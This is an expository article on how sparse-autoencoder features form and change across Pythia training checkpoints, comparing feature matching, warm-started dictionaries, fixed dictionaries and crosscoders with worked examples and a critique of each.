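# How sparse dictionary features emerge and change across training checkpoints

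## What does it mean for a feature to exist earlier in training?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at every step, over billions of tokens. Some developers save copies of the weights along the way, called *checkpoints*. Researchers who study the insides of these networks mostly work on the last checkpoint. One common tool is the sparse dictionary, which splits the model's internal state into many *features*, each active on few inputs, such as apostrophes or legal terms. A dictionary of the finished model doesn't show whether a feature formed in the first percent of training or the last, or how much it changed afterward.

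If most features form early, the bulk of training only refines existing features, and anyone who wants to change what a model represents has little time to do it. If they form late, there is more time to intervene, but an early checkpoint reveals little about the finished model. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour and intervene during training, rather than treat models as fixed artefacts and patch bad behaviour afterwards. Doing this for features requires knowing when they form, which depends on what "exist" means. At least four definitions are in use, and they can give different answers for the same feature.

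### Activations and the residual stream

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These are its *activations*. Most of the work on features over training looks at one set of them, the *residual stream*, which is a running total. In a transformer, the standard architecture, a token enters as a vector $h_0$. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the output of its MLP, which transforms each position on its own. After layer $\ell$ the total is

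$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

In Pythia-160M, a small model common in this literature, that vector has 768 entries. After the last layer, a matrix called the *readout* turns it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

An untrained model already carries information about which token it is processing, because $h_0$ stays in the sum. The residual stream also has no preferred axes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that rotating the whole space leaves the computation unchanged, as long as everything that takes input from it is rotated too.

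Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called *superposition*, and it would do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

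If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to recover the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that attempts this while the language model itself stays frozen. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. The version below follows Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into $n$ feature activations $z$, with $n$ much larger than the length of $x$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

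$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$. The feature adds this vector, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction. The feature's *firing pattern* is the set of inputs on which $z_i$ is positive, together with the value of $z_i$ on each. It is easy to confuse the decoder direction with the firing pattern when looking at only one checkpoint.

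The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it produces the sparsity. Counting the active features would be more natural, but the count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimise it. L1 instead penalises every unit of activation equally. Suppose a single feature with a decoder direction of length one is present at strength $s$, with no interference from other features. The autoencoder minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ over the activation $z$, which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Weak features therefore switch off, and the autoencoder understates the strength of every feature that stays on.

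Researchers usually fix the decoder columns at unit length. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues enforce sparsity more directly. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right),$$

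and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as choosing $K$ vectors out of the dictionary's $n$ and adding them up with weights. The number of active features is then a setting instead of an outcome of tuning $\lambda$, and the shrinkage disappears. For a sense of scale, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used $k = 32$ and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the residual stream, which for Pythia-160M means 32 active features out of 49,152.

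A feature is an entry in a learned dictionary, and the model need not use it as a unit. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the features found also depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed. When a feature is missing from an early dictionary, the model may have lacked it, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

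### Pythia and its checkpoints

Studying features earlier in training requires saved weights from that stage, which few developers release. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys model families and lists no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0 (the random starting weights), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on doubling to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total.

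Some papers date events in steps, others in tokens or percentages of training.

| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Papers convert between training steps and tokens loosely. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) labels Pythia checkpoints as 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The last figure is 143,000 steps at a rounded two million tokens each, so it is presumably the same final checkpoint that others put at 300 billion. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) matches step 1,000 to the 2.5-billion-token mark at which earlier work saw induction heads form (attention heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it). By the table, 2.5 billion tokens is nearer step 1,200.

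The checkpoint schedule makes that looseness hard to avoid. No checkpoints exist between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so an event dated to "around step 1,000" could have happened anywhere in a stretch of about three billion tokens. That stretch is a small part of the run, but much of the change seems to happen there.

### Four tests

Take one feature from the dictionary of the finished model, and one earlier checkpoint. Was the feature already there?

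The most lenient standard counts a feature as present at an early checkpoint if a *linear probe* can predict, from that checkpoint's activations, which tokens the final feature fires on. A linear probe is a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted such probes separately at every checkpoint they studied. A good score shows that the information is present and linearly separable, but not that the early model used it. A feature that fires on one particular token should pass even at step 0, because $h_0$ differs from token to token. Van der Wal and colleagues caution that ordinary probes can map even random representations to the right labels, and they add a term to the probe's loss to guard against this.

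The firing test needs a dictionary for the early checkpoint as well. The test is to run the same text through both models and look for an early feature whose activations rise and fall with those of the final feature. This is stricter than the probe because the early dictionary must contain a separate feature for the pattern, though that feature can lie in any direction in the space.

The direction test measures location using the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04, so a value of 0.3 would already be a substantial resemblance.

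The remaining test is to remove the feature and record how the model's output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, it mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as expected. Removing features one at a time is slow, so Ge and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying a feature's activation by the slope of some performance measure with respect to that activation. *Crosscoding Through Time* also tracks features by their indirect effect on predictions. A feature's effect on the output depends on the layers after it, which are also being trained, so the effect can change even when the feature does not.

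### A feature that turns by 90 degrees

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the feature fires on names of weekdays. Its decoder direction is (1, 0) at checkpoint A and (0, 1) at the later checkpoint B. At each checkpoint, the encoder computes the feature's strength as the dot product of the activation with that checkpoint's decoder direction and sets negative values to zero.

| Token | Activation at A | Activation at B | Strength at A | Strength at B |
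|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Friday | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| table | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| of | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The strengths are identical, so the firing patterns correlate perfectly, but the cosine between the directions is $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$. B's weekday feature therefore existed unchanged at A according to the firing test, but did not exist there according to the direction test.

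Whether a probe detects the feature at B depends on whether we refit it there. A new probe at B works perfectly by flagging any token whose second coordinate exceeds 1. The old probe from A flags tokens whose first coordinate exceeds 1, so it would flag nothing at B.

To measure the feature's effect on predictions, suppose the readout row for "morning" is (1, 0) at checkpoint A. Removing the feature from "Monday" then lowers the score for "morning" by 3. If the row has turned to (0, 1) by checkpoint B, removing the feature still lowers the score by 3. If the row has stayed at (1, 0), removing the feature doesn't change the score, so the feature has lost its effect without any change in when it fires.

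In this example, every activation rotated by the same 90 degrees, so the angles between tokens are unchanged, and one could call the change a relabelling of axes. A single feature could instead rotate by 90 degrees while its neighbours stay fixed, which would be a real rearrangement. The cosine between the feature's old and new directions is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the features' directions relative to each other.

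### The same disagreement in Pythia

Real models come close to the toy case. Ge and colleagues used a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once, so that each feature has one shared firing code but a separate direction per checkpoint. In Pythia-160M, features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their directions after it. This evidence has two limits. The crosscoder shares the firing code by design, so the shared code isn't independent evidence that the firing pattern held steady. The measurement also covers only features that begin to form around step 1,000. Their decoder vectors are short before then, so part of the apparent turn may come from early directions that were not yet well defined.

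Stecher and colleagues trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which avoids the first problem. They followed about fifty long-lived features in each model. At step 1,000, the features' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final patterns, but the cosine similarities between their directions and their final directions were near random. Some of the early agreement in firing patterns comes from selection, because they chose features that persisted and judged persistence by firing pattern.

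They also put the step-1,000 directions of these features into the finished model. This raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, while removing the features raised it by 0.90 and 0.52. So the early directions didn't help the finished model, and were perhaps slightly worse than nothing. The toy example suggests why. If we put A's direction into checkpoint B, "Monday" contributes (3, 0). The turned readout row gives zero for that, and the misplaced 3 falls on an axis that B uses for "table" and "of". The experiment doesn't show whether the features already had their effect at step 1,000, when they worked with the layers as they were then.

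Probes show a milder version of the same pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on most tasks levelled off near step 10,000, except in the smallest models. But the subspaces the probes used kept shifting, by about 20 degrees between successive checkpoints even at the end of training. Some of that shift may be noise from fitting the probes.

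The meaning of a term like "formed" therefore depends on the test a paper uses. Xu and colleagues call a feature "formed" once it has a stable meaning, which they judge from the texts that activate it most strongly. They place no condition on its direction. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the first 1% of training largely selects the features around which the model organises itself, and that the rest calibrates their geometry. Judged by their firing patterns, these features are therefore products of early training, although their directions, which the finished model also needs, are products of late training.

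## How can separate dictionaries be matched or carried forward between checkpoints?

Following a feature through training takes more than a dictionary at each checkpoint. It also takes a rule for deciding which entry at one checkpoint corresponds to which entry at the next, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't supply one. Entry 4,021 of one dictionary has no relation to entry 4,021 of another, because each autoencoder fills its list in an arbitrary order. One solution is to train the dictionaries separately and match their entries afterwards. Another is to start each dictionary from the previous one, so that the numbering carries over. The cheapest is to train a single dictionary and apply it to every checkpoint. (Crosscoders, which train on all the checkpoints at once, avoid the problem in a different way.)

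### Matching independent dictionaries

*Sparse Features Through Time* (2024) was an early attempt to match features between checkpoints, which Rogan Inglis completed in four weeks as a project for an AI alignment course. Inglis trained autoencoders on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and concluded that features could be matched reliably between them.

Stecher and colleagues used the same general approach on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Their procedure has five steps.

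1. Train an autoencoder at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, at four layers of each model. That makes 28 dictionaries per model.
2. Run the same 20,000 token positions through every checkpoint and record each feature's activations. A feature counts as *alive* if it fires on at least 0.5% of the positions, which is 100 of them.
3. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, correlate the activations of every feature $u$ in the earlier dictionary with those of every feature $v$ in the later one. The result is a table of Pearson correlations $r(u,v)$.
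4. Choose the one-to-one pairing that makes the sum of the correlations as large as possible.
5. Discard any pair with a correlation below 0.5. A feature in an accepted pair is *stable*. An earlier feature without a partner has *died*, and a later feature without one was *born*.

Step 4 is called Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that solves it. The number of possible pairings grows factorially with the number of features, but the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. A chain of stable matches is a feature's *lineage*. The roughly fifty long-lived features in each model are those whose lineages were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. In Pythia-160M, requiring five checkpoints instead of four reduces the number from 51 to 43, and requiring all six reduces it to 37.

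Matching on activations makes sense here because decoder directions rotate so much during training. In the weekday example, matching on directions would have counted one feature as disappearing and another as appearing.

### A worked example

Suppose the earlier dictionary contains features A, B and C, the later one contains X, Y and Z, and their activations correlate as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
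|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Hungarian matching pairs A with Y, B with X and C with Z, because their total correlation of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9 is the highest of the six possibilities. Pairing A with X, the highest single correlation in the table, would give at most 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5, with B matched to Y and C to Z. The correlation between C and Z is below the cut-off, so C died and Z was born, while A and B are stable.

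Other rules give other life histories. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, describes three of them. *One-way matching* gives each earlier feature its most similar later feature, even if another feature has already claimed it. *Mutual nearest neighbour* accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match. *Greedy matching* takes the highest similarity in the table, removes both features and repeats. Applied to the table above with a cut-off of 0.5, they give:

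| Rule | Accepted pairs | Died | Born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | A–Y, B–X | C | Z |
| One-way | A–X, B–X | C | Y, Z |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A–X | B, C | Y, Z |
| Greedy | A–X | B, C | Y, Z |

So the number of features counted as disappearing can double without any change in the model or the dictionaries. Hungarian matching tends to carry more features forward, but it can also match a feature to the wrong successor. Here it matches A to Y, although A resembles X more.

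### Splits, gaps and long chains

All one-to-one rules have trouble with features that split. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that features split between dictionaries of different widths and seeds, and that specific features can absorb general ones. Suppose an earlier feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a later feature fires on a subset of those tokens, a fraction $q$ of the total. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

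$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}},$$

which for rare features is close to $\sqrt{q/p}$. A feature that splits into two equal halves has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. Both halves pass the cut-off, but only one can have the match, so the procedure records one stable feature and one birth. If the feature splits into four equal parts, the correlations fall just below 0.5, and the record shows one death and four births. The model may still treat exactly the same tokens in exactly the same way. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes a softer alternative based on optimal transport, in which a feature can distribute its activation over several counterparts. That handles splits better, but a feature then no longer has a single successor to follow.

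If an autoencoder misses a feature at one checkpoint, the chain of matches for that feature breaks, and if the next autoencoder finds the feature again, it is counted as new. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, consider matching error-prone because the features an autoencoder finds depend on its seed, so they use a crosscoder instead.

The opposite error is to continue a lineage after the feature has changed. This can happen because correlation isn't transitive. If A correlates with B at 0.5 and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. A chain of barely accepted matches therefore doesn't show that the last feature resembles the first. Comparing each feature directly with its final version solves this, and Stecher and colleagues do so for their long-lived features.

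A correlation cut-off of 0.5 is well above chance, since unrelated features compared on 20,000 positions would typically correlate at around ±0.01. It's less clear that 0.5 separates "same" from "different". When EleutherAI matched the directions of two dictionaries for the same Pythia-160M layer, the similarities formed a high group and a low group, so a cut-off could be placed between them. Correlations between checkpoints may not have such a gap, because a feature can change gradually.

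### Are the dictionaries good enough to match?

The bigger worry about Stecher and colleagues' design is how little data they used. They trained each autoencoder for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 activation vectors, or 256,000 tokens in total. (One of their appendices gives 128,000, which doesn't fit those settings.) For Pythia-160M, the dictionary has 49,152 features and about 75 million weights. With 32 features active per token, the average feature fires about 167 times during training, and rare features fire much less often.

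Other studies trained dictionaries on far more tokens. Xu and colleagues used 300 million to train their first dictionary for Pythia-410M. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries for Pythia-70M trained on 50 million to a billion tokens. Even the smallest of these budgets is nearly 200 times that of Stecher and colleagues.

An undertrained dictionary is likely to be noisy, and noise breaks the lineages that link features across checkpoints. This would inflate the counts of feature births and deaths. The features that survive seven independent trainings would also be a selected group, probably the easiest to learn.

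The rule for which features count as alive also favors features that fire often. If 32 of 49,152 features fire on each token, the average firing rate is 0.065%, and a feature has to fire almost eight times as often, or on about 0.5% of tokens, to count as alive. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 of the 196,608 features in the four dictionaries passed, or 1.2%. The rule excludes features for moderately common words, though a feature for a comma can pass. It also counts a feature as dead if its firing rate drops from 0.6% to 0.4%, even though the feature may have become more precise.

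Stecher and colleagues ran a control with a larger budget of 5,000 steps at batch size 256, or 1.28 million tokens. It found 38 active features, compared with 37 in the original dictionary, and they conclude that undertraining doesn't explain the low count. But they give figures only for layer 11 of Pythia-160M at the end of training, and that layer is unusual. Its active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, and it contributes none of the long-lived features. The control is good evidence that the collapse in that layer is real, but it provides little evidence about the layers that supply the main results.

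Even there, the extra data improved the reconstruction, raising its score from −0.33 to about 0.01. The score comes from feeding the reconstructed activations back into the model. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0 means that it predicts no better than when a constant average replaces the layer. Two layers of Pythia-410M scored 0.58 and 0.33 with the ordinary budget. All of these scores are well below 1, so the dictionaries leave out much of what the model uses.

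They also repeated the analysis from other initialisations, three for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, though the features themselves may have differed. The design seems adequate for following broad features that fire often, but poor for estimating how many features form or disappear in total.

### Starting each dictionary from the last

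Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, avoids matching by giving each checkpoint's autoencoder a *warm start* from the previous one's weights. It trains an ordinary autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then continues training a copy on the second checkpoint's activations, and so on for each later checkpoint. Feature 4,021 at one checkpoint is then by definition the successor of feature 4,021 at the one before.

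Carrying a dictionary forward also takes much less training than starting from scratch. For Pythia-410M, the first dictionary took 300 million tokens, the next four took 5 million each, and the rest took 15 million each. The schedule uses every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, for a total of 57 dictionaries and about 1.1 billion tokens. Training each from scratch would have taken about 17 billion. The shorter training allows a much finer timeline than seven checkpoints.

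The method depends on activations changing little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues support this with what they call the training-step continuity theorem. It has two assumptions. The gradient of the training loss never has a length above $G$, and moving the weights below the layer by some distance moves an activation by at most $L$ times that distance. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$. The activation of a given token in a given text therefore moves by at most

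$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \le \eta L G.$$

For any tolerance $\epsilon$, a learning rate below $\epsilon / (LG)$ keeps the change below $\epsilon$.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only a single step. Over $N$ steps the changes can add up, and the bound becomes $N \eta L G$. Neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 to step 23,000, and 5,000 steps apart after that, so the bound between them is 1,000 to 5,000 times looser than the one-step bound. Only the first few checkpoints, at steps 0, 1 and 2, are close to the single-step case.

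The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Each weight therefore moves by roughly $\eta$ whether its gradients are large or small, so a bound on the gradient no longer guarantees a short step. A similar result would hold with $G$ replaced by roughly $\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of weights below the layer, but $\sqrt{P}$ is in the thousands even for small models. Xu and colleagues don't estimate $L$ or $G$ for any model, so their version doesn't give a numerical bound either. They acknowledge that real training may deviate from the assumptions.

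Even if activations changed only slightly, that wouldn't show that each dictionary entry still tracks the same feature. The theorem doesn't cover how the autoencoder responds to such changes, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### What Xu and colleagues checked

The first check compares the last dictionary in the warm-started chain with one trained from scratch on the same checkpoint. The two had similar total loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active features, but the warm-started dictionary converged much faster.

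These are all totals over the dictionary, and two dictionaries can agree on them while containing different features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a simple linear autoencoder. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular decoder directions of length one, and rotate them among themselves with a matrix $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

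so both decoders reconstruct every input identically. The feature activations, however, change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, an input that used to activate one feature at strength 1 now activates both, at strengths of 0.71 and −0.71.

A sparse autoencoder has less freedom than this because its activations can't be negative and splitting one feature across two entries reduces sparsity, which Xu and colleagues also compared. But two equally sparse dictionaries can still divide the same activations differently. The check shows that the warm start produces a dictionary of normal quality, but not that a given entry has represented the same feature from start to finish.

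The second check runs the chain backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first. Xu and colleagues worried that early dictionaries might use up the available entries and leave no room for features that appear later. A backward chain avoids this problem because it begins with the mature features. Both chains gave results with the same overall shape for how quickly the texts that activate a feature come to resemble each other and for how similar a feature's current direction is to its final one.

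This makes it unlikely that the trends come from running the chain forwards. But each dictionary in the backward chain also starts from its neighbour, so both chains share any tendency of entries to stay where they were. One version of the first measure barely depends on the chain. It takes the texts that activate a feature most strongly at the last checkpoint and compares the model's own activations on those texts at earlier checkpoints. Reversing the chain can change which texts are chosen, but not how the model represents them. A better test would be to train a few dictionaries from scratch at intermediate checkpoints and see whether they contain the features found in the chain's dictionaries at those checkpoints.

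Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an entry's index is not a fully reliable way to track a feature. Features that start out distinct can merge, and some entries move from one token to another, which they call *shifting*. When an entry shifts, its index stays the same whether the model has changed what it represents or the autoencoder has dropped one feature and reused its place for another. In a small GPT-2 replication they tested, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics and say it isn't meant to enforce strict consistency.

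Independent dictionaries therefore tend to break lineages that should continue, while warm starts can extend a lineage past the point where it should end. If both methods show the same pattern, it is unlikely to come from either error alone.

### Applying one dictionary to every checkpoint

The third method trains one autoencoder on a reference checkpoint and leaves it unchanged. Feeding it activations from another checkpoint shows whether each feature still fires on the same inputs. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, use this method on an image classifier. For each feature, they rank the images by how strongly the feature fires at the reference checkpoint and again at another checkpoint, then correlate the two rankings.

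A high score is strong evidence that the feature was already there, since the same weighted sum of activations picks out the same inputs. Järve and colleagues point out that a low score is harder to interpret, because the feature may be absent or may have rotated, shifted or split.

In the weekday example, this fails badly because the feature from checkpoint B responds to the second axis, which represents "table" and "of" at checkpoint A. If we apply B's dictionary to A, the feature gives 0 for both weekdays, 1 for "table" and 2 for "of". The rank correlation is −0.89, though A represents weekdays just as clearly as B does.

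McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to separate the two explanations in a real model. McCann trained a dictionary on layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at step 3,000 and applied it to the same layer at step 143,000. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. The dictionary scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the later one, which is much worse than always returning the average.

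McCann then looked for a single rotation that would line up the two checkpoints. Let the rows of $A_{\text{early}}$ and $A_{\text{late}}$ be the activations of both checkpoints on the same tokens, with the averages subtracted. The rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \|A_{\text{late}}\,O - A_{\text{early}}\|_F,$$

where $O$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. This is called the *orthogonal Procrustes problem* and has an exact solution. After McCann rotated the later activations by $R$, the unchanged dictionary scored 0.73.

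Most of the failure therefore came from a change of axes, which looks the same as a loss of features when the dictionary is held fixed. No single rotation closed the rest of the gap, from 0.73 to 0.907. McCann notes that this result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one model. The score also describes the dictionary as a whole, so it can be high even when many features no longer fire on the right tokens. When McCann moved dictionaries between Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, rotation brought explained variance up to between 0.85 and 0.99, but a feature's activations in the two models still correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer. McCann doesn't report these feature-by-feature correlations for the two checkpoints.

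Järve and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by adding independent dictionaries. For each reference feature, they also find the best match in a dictionary trained separately on the other checkpoint, then keep the higher of the two scores. The added match can give a high score to a feature that has rotated, and the first score can still be high if the second autoencoder missed the feature. However, this method is biased towards finding features. Each dictionary has 960 features, so the best match will often correlate somewhat with the reference feature by chance. Several reference features can also match the same candidate, and taking the maximum can only raise the score.

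## How does a crosscoder give every checkpoint the same list of features?

Matching tends to break lineages and warm starts can overextend them, because in both cases each dictionary trains on one checkpoint at a time. A *crosscoder* is a single sparse autoencoder that trains on all the checkpoints together, so they share one numbered list of features from the start. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design to compare the layers of a model, or one model with another. Ge and colleagues then applied it to the checkpoints of a single training run.

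### One code, many decoders

Running the same text through every checkpoint gives, for each token, one activation vector $x_t$ per checkpoint $t$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds up the encoder outputs to get a single list of feature activations $z$, the shared code. Each checkpoint's own decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared code:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t\, x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^t\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^t.$$

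Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^t$, written $d_i^t$ below, is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. With 32 checkpoints, a feature has one code and 32 decoder directions. Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same if it fires on the same data, even when its direction changes. The weekday feature that turned by 90 degrees would be one entry in the crosscoder's list, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a norm of 1 at both checkpoints.

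The encoder sums contributions from all the checkpoints, so the code for a token depends on the finished model's activations as much as on those from step 0. A feature can therefore have a positive code on a token that the early model didn't treat in any special way. Only the early model's decoder reflects what that model did. If the early model's activations don't shift in a consistent direction when the feature fires, there is no direction for its decoder to learn for that feature.

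### Why the norm shrinks where a feature is absent

The loss in the original design is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i^t\|.$$

The lengths of the decoder directions, or *decoder norms*, don't need to be fixed here, because the penalty multiplies each activation by the norm.

Suppose a feature is on at strength 1, and at checkpoint $t$ the other features leave unexplained a part of the activation that has length $s$ and always points the same way. The best decoder vector points that way too. The penalty shortens it to $s - \lambda/2$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, just as L1 shrinks activations in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that accounts for a length of 1 at the last checkpoint gets a norm of 0.8 there. Where the feature is absent, $s$ is zero and the norm goes to zero, because any positive norm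 would add both error and penalty. The norm also goes to zero where $s$ is 0.1, although the feature is weakly present there.

Lindsey and colleagues penalise the sum of the norms of a feature's decoder vectors. An alternative is to join the vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. The two penalties treat small norms differently. Suppose a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint. Giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second checkpoint raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$. The sum penalises the small norm about 20 times as much, so the norm disappears unless it clearly improves the reconstruction. The joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, but it is worse at showing which checkpoints a feature belongs to.

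### A gate that depends on the checkpoint

With a plain ReLU, a feature that is on for a token is on at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues use a *JumpReLU* instead, which switches a feature off below a learned threshold $\tau_i$. They apply the threshold to the size of the feature's contribution at each checkpoint:

$$z_i^t = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\, \|d_i^t\| > \tau_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

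He et al. use the same gate in a crosscoder fitted to weights instead of activations. They explain that a threshold on the code alone would again make a feature active for a token everywhere or nowhere.

The thresholds start training at 0.1. At that value, a token with a code of 0.5 passes where the norm is 1, because the contribution is 0.5, but fails where the norm is 0.1. A token with a code of 2 passes at both. The firing pattern can therefore differ between checkpoints, but the tokens a feature fires on where its norm is smaller can only be a subset of those it fires on where its norm is larger.

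Ge and colleagues also changed the penalty. The penalty on a contribution of size $c$ is based on $\tanh(c)$, which levels off at 1, so strong features barely shrink. But for small $c$, $\tanh(c)$ is close to $c$, so weak contributions are penalized much as they are under L1. With this gate, inactive features keep a small positive norm instead of reaching exactly zero. A second factor increases the penalty on features that fire more often.

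### The Pythia crosscoders and their cost

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. Their main crosscoders cover layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, both middle layers. The dictionaries have between 6,144 and 98,304 features for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. Each crosscoder trained on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text collection. That is about 3,000 times as many tokens as Stecher and colleagues used for their autoencoders, so undertraining is much less of a worry.

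Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights ($2 \times 32 \times 98{,}304 \times 768$), 30 times as many as the model it describes. It also processes 25.6 billion activation vectors, 800 million from each checkpoint, whereas Xu and colleagues' whole chain of 57 warm-started dictionaries used about 1.1 billion.

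*Crosscoding Through Time* estimates that training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, for models of about a billion parameters, takes roughly 6 hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

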